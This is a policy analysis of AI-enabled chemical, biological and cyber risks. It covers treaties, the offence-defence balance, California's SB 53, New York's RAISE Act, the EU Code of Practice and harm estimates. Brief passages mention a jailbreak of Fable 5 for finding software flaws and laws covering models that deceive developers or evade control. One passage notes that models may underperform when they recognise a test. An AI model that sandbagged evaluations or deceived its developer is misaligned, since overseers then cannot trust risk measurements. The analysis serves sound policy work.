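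In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to help with detection, decisions and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. The defensive gain against chemical weapons is probably modest, because faster warnings don't supply antidotes to ambulances that lack them.

### Repairing computers

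To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and the owner of each computer has to install it. AI can greatly speed up the early steps. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes per task.

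In 2026, AI work on software flaws moved from contests to software in everyday use. People still have to check and repair the flaws that are found. Anthropic's first partners found 10,000 with Mythos Preview, and a team handling twenty a day would need 500 working days to check and repair them all. Many teams share the work, but volunteers maintain some of the most widely used programs and may receive reports faster than they can deal with them.

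Installing patches is harder to speed up. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a patch on machines it can't switch off, and some old equipment no longer receives patches. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier. It also used stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. Google has since seen attackers turn a patch into a working attack within hours, so owners who wait three months now run a much greater risk.

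Backups and recovery limit the damage after a successful attack, as when Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya. But an organisation that keeps its backups on the same network may lose them too.

### What the treaties prohibit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It defines them by their intended purpose, so the ban would cover a weapon made from a new compound that an AI model invented. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits factories that handle listed chemicals and confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Inspections are less useful against a small hidden workshop or an unlisted compound, and a government can violate the treaty, as Syria did after joining in 2013.

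The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited developing and keeping biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union was already a party to the treaty in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and officials blamed contaminated meat. Later investigators mapped the victims' movements and found that the cases lay downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times. Biological weapons would be harder to inspect for than chemical ones, because a laboratory can grow a weapon from a tiny sample using equipment that vaccine makers also need.

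No treaty bans cyber weapons. A ban would be almost impossible to verify, because a hacking tool can be copied in seconds and many states want to keep theirs for spying. In 2015 the members of the United Nations endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, but this did not stop Russian military hackers from releasing the NotPetya malware two years later. Two crime treaties, the Budapest Convention of 2001 and a UN convention adopted in 2024, commit their parties to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. These treaties do little against a government that protects its own hackers.

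All these treaties bind states, so they affect a lone attacker only through national laws and police. Their main value against the novice in the companies' threat models is that they oblige governments to have such laws.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this balance can shift as both sides invest more. In their model of attacks on software, extra investment first helps the attacker, who finds gaps that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender finds nearly all the gaps, and further investment favours the defender.

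A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not found and repaired:

chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds | Attacker succeeds if a fifth of repairs are never installed |
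|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 90% |

When both sides' chance of finding a given flaw rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the attacker gains. As it rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the defender gains, but only if people install the repairs. If a fifth of the repairs are never installed, the attacker still succeeds nine times in ten, however good the defender is at finding flaws. Giving defenders early access to a model temporarily gives them a better chance than attackers of finding flaws, but it doesn't get the repairs installed.

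CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) is more pessimistic. It says that older AI tools have helped defenders work at scale, but that frontier AI may favour attackers, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. A defender has to check a whole network, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. At $168 for a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's simulated attacks are cheap enough to weaken this point for large companies, but not for a village clinic.

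For biology, the most direct study comes from the research institute RAND. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues, identifies five asymmetries, and Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises them. Four favour the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- Creating a pathogen may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions.
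- Defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and any engineered variants, while an attacker needs only one.
- An attacker can fail and try again, but one successful attack could be a catastrophe.

Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, and the study expects even this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

Comparing the costs of attack and defence makes attack look easier than it has been. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and its biological programme still failed, so the price of one pathogen is a poor guide to the price of a successful attack. Vaccines and hospitals also protect people from natural disease, so only part of their cost counts as defence against terrorists. An attacker can keep failing only while nobody notices, and better screening could change that. The argument about speed is the hardest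 to answer, because a software company can send the same repair to a billion devices, while each person has to receive a vaccine and wait for the body to respond.

Chemical attacks share only some of these asymmetries. The attacker can also choose the time and place, and a successful attack can cost very little compared with guarding every public building. But a single failure of defence does limited harm, because a chemical agent doesn't multiply.

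### Is a single "balance" misleading?

An essay from the newsletter The Course Correct argues that there is no single offence-defence balance. It defines a balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, for one goal in one conflict. In its example, an invader must spend three times as much as the defender to seize half of a mountainous country, but only the same amount to seize all of it, because the defender's small population can't guard everywhere. Making the mountains harder to attack could even persuade the invader to try to take the whole country.

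In all three domains, the balance between attack and defense depends on the particular attack and target. The same software flaw may be useless against a phone that updates itself but ideal against a factory that can't stop its machines to install a fix. The balance also differs between a chemical attack on one room and one meant to kill thousands. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and finds the field "too multifaceted for a single answer".

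The essay also warns that a defence can remove a reason not to attack. Many states avoid contagious weapons because the disease might reach their own people. A state that could protect its population, for example with a vaccine it kept to itself, would have less to fear. This objection applies far more to rival states than to a lone terrorist, who may not care whom he infects and does not need to be deterred from stockpiling vaccines. "Offence-dominant" is therefore a reasonable description of biology when such a person mounts a contagious attack, but it does not reliably predict what a government will do.

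### Can biology borrow from cybersecurity?

*Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* proposes that biosecurity stop relying on fixed lists of known threats. Companies once protected their networks by guarding the perimeter, but many now assume that an intruder will get in and also check every user and device inside. The paper proposes applying the same approach to biology by tracking designs securely, testing defences with simulated attacks and sharing intelligence about threats.

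Simulated attacks carry over well from cybersecurity to biosecurity. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) cites banks that hire experts to break into their own systems, and NIST will now test DNA suppliers in a similar way. Patching carries over too, as long as the flaw is in software. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the programs that screen DNA orders. They had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times.

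The lesson of assuming that an intruder will get in is harder to apply in biology. A company can wipe an infected computer and restore its files. The nearest biological equivalents are defences that work against many pathogens, and Turner recommends cleaner indoor air and rapid tests. These could slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the cause, but they can't undo the harm to people who have already fallen ill.

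Openness may be the software security practice that fits biology worst. Security researchers usually publish a software flaw once a patch is ready, because publication pushes owners to install it. If a biological weakness takes years to repair, publishing it mostly helps attackers. For that reason, Sentinel Bio wants to keep the names of careless DNA suppliers secret, though this also means honest customers can't avoid them.

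## How do laws and governments treat the three domains?

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and following its Code of Practice is one way for companies to comply. All three jurisdictions group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones in a single category (CBRN) and deal with cyberattacks separately. They treat CBRN weapons similarly, but California's rules may not cover a cyberattack that the European rules do.

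### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

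- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Tokyo subway attack would meet California's threshold if more than 50 of the thousands of injuries were serious. The anthrax letters infected 22 people, so they could meet it only through the cost of the damage.

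The law's definition covers cases in which a model gives expert advice to someone building a biological or chemical weapon, even though that person directs the project. It does not cover cases in which a person directs a computer break-in with a model's help, however good that help is.

Suppose a criminal has a model write a self-spreading program, checks the code, releases it and causes $10 billion in damage. The criminal could go to prison under ordinary computer-crime laws, but the attack would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the model did nothing unsupervised, helped with no CBRN weapon and obeyed its user. SB 53 therefore wouldn't require the developer to assess that danger beforehand or report the attack afterwards. The law also covers models that evade their developer's control, and the state might argue that a jailbroken model has done so. But that clause describes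 something the model does, and in a jailbreak the user defeats the controls.

Real attacks can be harder to classify, because SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the operators approved each important step, so a human was clearly supervising. In one theft, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates set general goals and left nearly all the work to AI. A developer could call that supervision, but a regulator could argue that people can't supervise an attack on a network they don't understand. If models become more independent, the law will cover more attacks even if its wording stays the same.

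SB 53's findings, which give the legislature's reasons for acting, list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger alongside biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't explain why the definition is narrower. One possible reason is that criminals have always hacked with ordinary software, and legislators may not have wanted to hold AI developers responsible for every hacker who uses their products.

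The single-incident rule also leaves out most cybercrime. Two thousand separate break-ins that cost $600,000 each cause $1.2 billion in damage, but none comes close to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the extra harm from unrestricted access to a strong hacking model would come from small attacks of this kind.

Chemical and biological advice has its own exclusion, which covers information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This writes the idea of uplift into law. Because other foundation models don't count as public sources, a developer can't excuse a new model by pointing out that last year's gave the same answer. The rule therefore avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. The phrase "substantially similar form" is open to dispute. If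 a model combines facts from forty papers into one plan, the developer could claim the exclusion because every fact was already public, but a regulator could object that no public source contained the plan.

### What the law requires of companies

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies. The company can weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives some legal force to promises that companies once made voluntarily, but companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and the law doesn't let the state block a release.

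Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report its model's deception before anyone is hurt, but might never have to report a human-directed theft of millions of medical records.

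New York's RAISE Act was originally meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced critical harm with California's "catastrophic risk". This roughly halved the number of victims needed but required the harm to come from a single incident. Like California's definition, the original bill covered only CBRN weapons and autonomous conduct, so neither version covered a hack that a person directs.

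The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states otherwise require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

The states also differ in how they will review their laws. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report from 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends. It could propose extending the law to cover human-directed cyberattacks.

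### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. CSET notes that developers who follow it must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code's definitions of the CBRN and cyber risks both include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. The CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. The cyber risk covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including those on critical infrastructure, and its definition does not require the model to act alone.

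The table applies both definitions to five invented events.

| Event | California, and New York as amended | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a novice expert help with a chemical weapon that could seriously injure 100 people | Covered | Covered |
| A person has a model write malware and releases it, causing $10 billion in damage | Not covered | Covered |
| An unsupervised agent attacks a power grid, and 60 people die | Covered | Covered |
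| Criminals use AI for thousands of simple frauds that cost $2 billion in total | Not covered, because no single incident is large enough | Unclear, because the attacks are numerous but not sophisticated |
| A model's advice causes an accident in a civilian virus laboratory | Not covered as CBRN, because nobody was making a weapon | Covered if the model significantly raised the risk |

For both CBRN and cyber, the Code requires the company to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, then repeat the assessment. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", so the Code can be used in biology, where Anterola and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to set a numerical limit.

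The company must also define measurable tiers of ability for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's main framework has only two cyber levels, and GPT-6 Astra has already reached the higher one, Critical, so those levels alone would not satisfy this rule. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold.

Both companies have signed the Code, so for European purposes they need cyber tiers that their main policies don't provide. They can set these out in a separate document for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, and it probably treats CBRN as one category again because the laws do.

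The Code requires outside evaluators to test a model for each risk unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complained that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to arrange such a check or show that an exception applied.

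The Code doesn't require a company to test chemical abilities separately, so they could be overlooked. It requires only that the company's methods suit CBRN risk as a whole. A company could offer biological tests in place of chemical ones, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept them.

The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company has met its duties under the AI Act. But the Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

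### Official guidance and testing

The most detailed American guidance is NIST's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025. NIST describes its recommendations as voluntary. The draft has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. It defines cyber misuse as using a model to "assist with or automate" malicious operations, so it covers the human-directed attacks that the California and New York laws leave out.

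The appendices differ in their assumptions about attackers. NIST expects that restricting access and verifying users can manage many chemical and biological risks, because these measures keep out unsophisticated people. In cyber, it warns that attackers are so numerous and varied that a company often can't predict how each might misuse a model, but still has to consider the differences between them.

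For chemistry and biology, NIST suggests matching access to the kind of help a user wants.

| Kind of ability | Examples | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual use | Reviewing literature, planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual use | Laboratory coaching, running automated equipment | Proof that the user belongs to an institution, and closer monitoring |
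| Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a weapon, getting past suppliers' checks | Highly restricted access, strong security and continuous monitoring |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access programmes for biology work similarly, and malicious scientists with good credentials could get past either company's checks.

The appendix covers both fields, but its practical advice leans towards biology. When NIST recommends working with suppliers, it lists DNA companies, collections of pathogen strains, remotely operated laboratories and contract research firms, but doesn't mention companies that sell chemicals. Someone following the advice could therefore do a good deal to keep materials from biological attackers without doing anything to keep them from chemical attackers.

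The US and British governments also run institutes that test models. In June 2025 the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British government had renamed its own institute, AISI, four months earlier to stress security. AISI's remit includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

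The institutes' public results are a poor guide to how they divide their time. AISI can publish how many steps of a simulated intrusion a model completed without helping anyone attack a real company. A similar account of a biological test could show an attacker which steps are hard and how a model got past them. NIST advises companies to consider sharing such findings only with a limited group, and notes that export controls and rules on dangerous research may restrict publication. A government could therefore do as much biological testing as cyber testing but publish far less about the biological results.

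### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why?

The strongest government intervention of 2026 was the order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used export law instead of an AI safety law. It came three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cited its national security powers and barred foreigners from access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, an article from the technology site Lowyat.NET, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly told the company that export controls applied to both models.

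The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the reason to be the jailbreak for finding software flaws, so the concern was apparently about cyber misuse. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also noted that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

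Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* gives more background, much of it from unnamed reports. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, were reportedly involved in taking the matter to the government, and the talks reached the Treasury Secretary. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and the company disputed how serious it was. The article describes the order as the first use of export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware such as chips.

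Both sides had a reasonable argument. If older models could find the same flaws, the demonstration showed almost no uplift. But officials may have worried more about what else the technique could make possible than about those flaws, and they may have had information that they didn't share with Anthropic.

An export order was also poorly suited to this purpose because it sorts users by nationality, which is a weak indicator of whether they are criminals. Under its terms, an American hacker could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not. In practice, neither could use it because Anthropic shut off access for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

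### Severity, immediacy or recent events?

The American state laws mostly base their coverage on severity. They cover expert advice on a CBRN weapon even if no attack has happened, but not a human-directed cyberattack that costs billions. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic published its account of the AI-run espionage campaign. New York adopted the same definition months after that account, so news of real attacks did not widen it, and the desire for matching state laws seems to have mattered more.

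Security agencies and the federal government have responded more to threats that seemed immediate. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a cyber warning. The order against Fable 5 came the same month. In November, the FBI warned about a free AI hacking tool. Criminals were already using AI to attack companies by then, so officials could point to real attacks rather than a hypothetical disaster.

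Biology drew official attention later in the year. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke about biological weapons in October, a month after Anthropic published its five cases, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. The new American policy on DNA screening came in November as an overdue replacement for earlier rules, not a quick response to those cases.

These dates are a poor guide to how seriously the US government takes cyber and biological risk. It acted against Fable 5 within three days, but this required only a letter to a single company, and the suspension was temporary. The screening policy sets standards for DNA suppliers and for every laboratory with federal life-science funding, and it will still apply when today's models are obsolete.

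The laws and both institutes' mandates give chemical weapons the same status as biological ones, but none of these measures from 2026 dealt with chemical weapons specifically. Severity alone does not explain the difference, because a large chemical release could easily injure more than 50 people, yet Congress has still not restored the chemical-site security programme that lapsed in July 2023. A lack of recent attacks is a more likely explanation. The best-known chemical attack by a non-state group happened more than thirty years ago, and no publicly known chemical attack has involved AI.

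## Which of the three is the greatest risk?

A biological weapon could do the most harm in a single attack, but criminals are already using AI in cyberattacks. Whether biology or cyber ranks first therefore depends on the measure. Chemical weapons don't rank first on any measure in the table, although there is also the least evidence about them.

| Measure | What ranks first | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
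| Worst case | Biology | How deadly and contagious an agent anyone could really make |
| Expected harm in a year | Cyber or biology | How many people an average man-made epidemic would kill |
| Nearness in time | Cyber | How much of today's cybercrime would have happened without AI |
| Harm that prevention could avert | Cyber or biology | How well the defences would work, and who would adopt them |

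### What would public access to a strong hacking model cost?

Anterola and colleagues start from the harm that cybercrime already does, about $500 billion a year worldwide. They take this figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and built their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and the world's spending on cybersecurity. The 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most victims never report to the FBI.

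They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals a login, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 each time, which comes to $80 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20 per cent more attempts, and that 12 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

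The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year.

| Attackers | Typical attacks | Added harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled criminals | Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled criminal groups | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion |
| Elite hackers and states | Attacks through unknown flaws, software suppliers or critical infrastructure | About $0.25 billion |

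Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their inputs are guesses. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and the extra attempts are their own assumption. For attacks on large companies, they used a success rate of 60 per cent because Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six runs out of ten. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent, which would cut the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

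Much of the $67.9 billion also has little to do with the abilities that made Mythos Preview famous. A model that never finished the simulated attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion a year under the same method, because it could help with ordinary crime.

The estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders. This matters most for phishing and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from less skilled criminals, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

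Other omissions make the estimate too low. It counts only extra attempts and leaves out criminals who already send phishing messages, who could use the model too. If their success rate also rose from 10 to 12 per cent, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion a year.

The estimate also gives little weight to catastrophic attacks. Its costliest kind of attack does $10 billion of damage on average, about as much as NotPetya did. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack would add $10 billion to the expected yearly harm, but nobody knows whether 1 per cent is close to the true probability.

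GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* looks at one way such an attack could happen. Worms are programs that spread by themselves, as NotPetya did. Better security has made them much harder to build, and states carried out the recent major attacks. GovAI expects that many others would use worms if AI made them easier to build. The paper's risk estimates draw on a small pilot survey from 2025, before Mythos existed, so they may already be out of date.

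### Why is there no such estimate for biology?

Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against records of real crimes. If phishing succeeds half as often as Anterola and colleagues assume, they can use those records to correct the figure. The team found no comparable records for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but they have no attacks to check their estimates against.

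Tests of AI models haven't filled the gap in the evidence. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote laboratory protocols with or without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

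Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological limit would need instead of proposing one. A panel of experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainty. The limit would apply only if AI helped with the practical stages, not just with planning.

### What do forecasters expect?

Because they lack data, researchers have asked people for estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

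Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the yearly risk is now 1.5 per cent.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had passed the test by then. The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but the later group apparently did not think o3's result had made an outbreak five times as likely.

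The median also does not show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Expected harm depends on the average probability, which high answers raise. If three people answered 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent, the median would be 0.3 per cent but the average would be 0.435 per cent.

Parry and colleagues then told the participants the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which AI had given novices no clear advantage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2 per cent. Participants also gave forecasts for an imagined repeat of the trial. Their median was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of AI users succeeded and only 5 per cent of the others did, and 0.3 per cent if AI gave no such advantage.

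### Converting deaths into dollars

Comparing these forecasts with the cyber estimate requires putting a dollar value on a death, as governments do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak as large if it caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies a value of $10 million per death.

The calculation also needs the risk that AI adds, which is 1.2 percentage points in the 2025 survey (from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent) and 0.4 points in the later survey (from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent). The table multiplies each increase by an assumed average death toll.

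| Average deaths in such an epidemic | Expected deaths a year if AI adds 1.2 points | In dollars | Expected deaths a year if AI adds 0.4 points | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | $12 billion | 400 | $4 billion |
| 1 million | 12,000 | $120 billion | 4,000 | $40 billion |
| 10 million | 120,000 | $1.2 trillion | 40,000 | $400 billion |
| 100 million | 1.2 million | $12 trillion | 400,000 | $4 trillion |

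If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, the expected harm from biological misuse exceeds the $67.9 billion estimate for cyber misuse once the average epidemic kills about 570,000 people. If AI adds only 0.4 points, the average epidemic would have to kill about 1.7 million. Neither survey gives an average death toll, because both asked only whether an epidemic would exceed a minimum size.

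The average death toll depends mostly on the rarest and worst epidemics. Suppose that 90 per cent of these epidemics kill 100,000 people, 9 per cent kill a million and 1 per cent kill 100 million (the shares are invented). The average is then 1.18 million deaths, and the worst 1 per cent account for about 85 per cent of it. With 1.2 percentage points of added risk, the expected harm is about $142 billion a year, twice the cyber estimate. If only one epidemic in 1,000 kills 100 million, and the share that kill 100,000 rises to make up the difference, the expected harm is about $34 billion a year, half the cyber estimate.

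The ranking can therefore depend on whether one epidemic in 100 or one in 1,000 leads to the very worst outcome, and we can't determine which from historical records. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts may also fail to anticipate some large-scale harms at all. If so, both totals could be too low by an unknown amount.

The added risk is uncertain too. The 2025 survey's 0.3 per cent was a forecast for 2028, so it already included whatever effect respondents expected AI to have. In the later survey, "human-caused" outbreaks included laboratory accidents, which are not misuse. The calculation also leaves out the economic damage of an epidemic. If the ratio of economic damage to deaths were the same as for COVID-19, including it would add less than a tenth.

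Some people will reject this conversion between money and deaths. At $10 million a death, $67.9 billion of cyber harm counts as much as 6,790 deaths, although most of it is money that victims lose to thieves or spend on recovery. Someone who cares only about deaths might rank biological misuse first even at 1,200 deaths a year, unless cyberattacks on hospitals and other essential services killed more than that.

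Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies set limits on risk but not base decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are "still highly unreliable". They also warn that a strict limit would give a company a reason to produce an artificially low estimate. They advise companies to use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds.

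### What is missing for chemistry?

Anterola and colleagues made no estimate for chemical weapons, and the two forecasting surveys asked only about disease outbreaks. A comparable estimate would require the number of people who attempt a chemical attack, their chance of success at each stage with and without AI, and the likely number of victims. A laboratory trial with harmless reactions and a survey that asked about chemical attacks separately could each provide part of these figures.

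Even without those numbers, a rough comparison is possible because the harm from a chemical attack depends on how much of the agent is used. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people, a loss of $140 million if each death is valued at $10 million. Matching the cyber estimate would take about 485 more attacks of that size every year, or about seven that each killed 1,000 people. No terrorist group has carried out a chemical attack that deadly, though states have. If AI led to one every ten years, the expected harm would be 100 deaths, or $1 billion, a year.

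These figures leave out injuries, which outnumbered deaths by several hundred to one in Tokyo. They still suggest that chemical weapons come third in expected harm unless AI makes large attacks much easier. This is a reason to spend less on chemical misuse than on the other two risks, but not to skip testing AI models for it, because nobody has measured how much easier AI makes a chemical attack.

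### Do expert rankings settle the question?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the 24 risks compared, the experts most often put "weapons and cyberattacks" among their three greatest concerns (26.8 per cent did so).

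This result can't show which of the three domains is worst, because one category covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, explosives, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of this category causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 21 per cent. They expected the chance to fall to 12 per cent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

Spread evenly over five years, 21 per cent is about 4.6 per cent a year, or 15 times the 0.3 per cent that the median expert gave for a large man-made epidemic. The wider category explains part of the gap, and the definition of a catastrophe probably explains more. Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. Ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold, but an epidemic would have to be enormous to kill a million people.

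*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked instead about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. These thresholds work out to $2 billion in damage per death, a very different ratio from the other survey's.

| Survey | Deaths required | Or damage required | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
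| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

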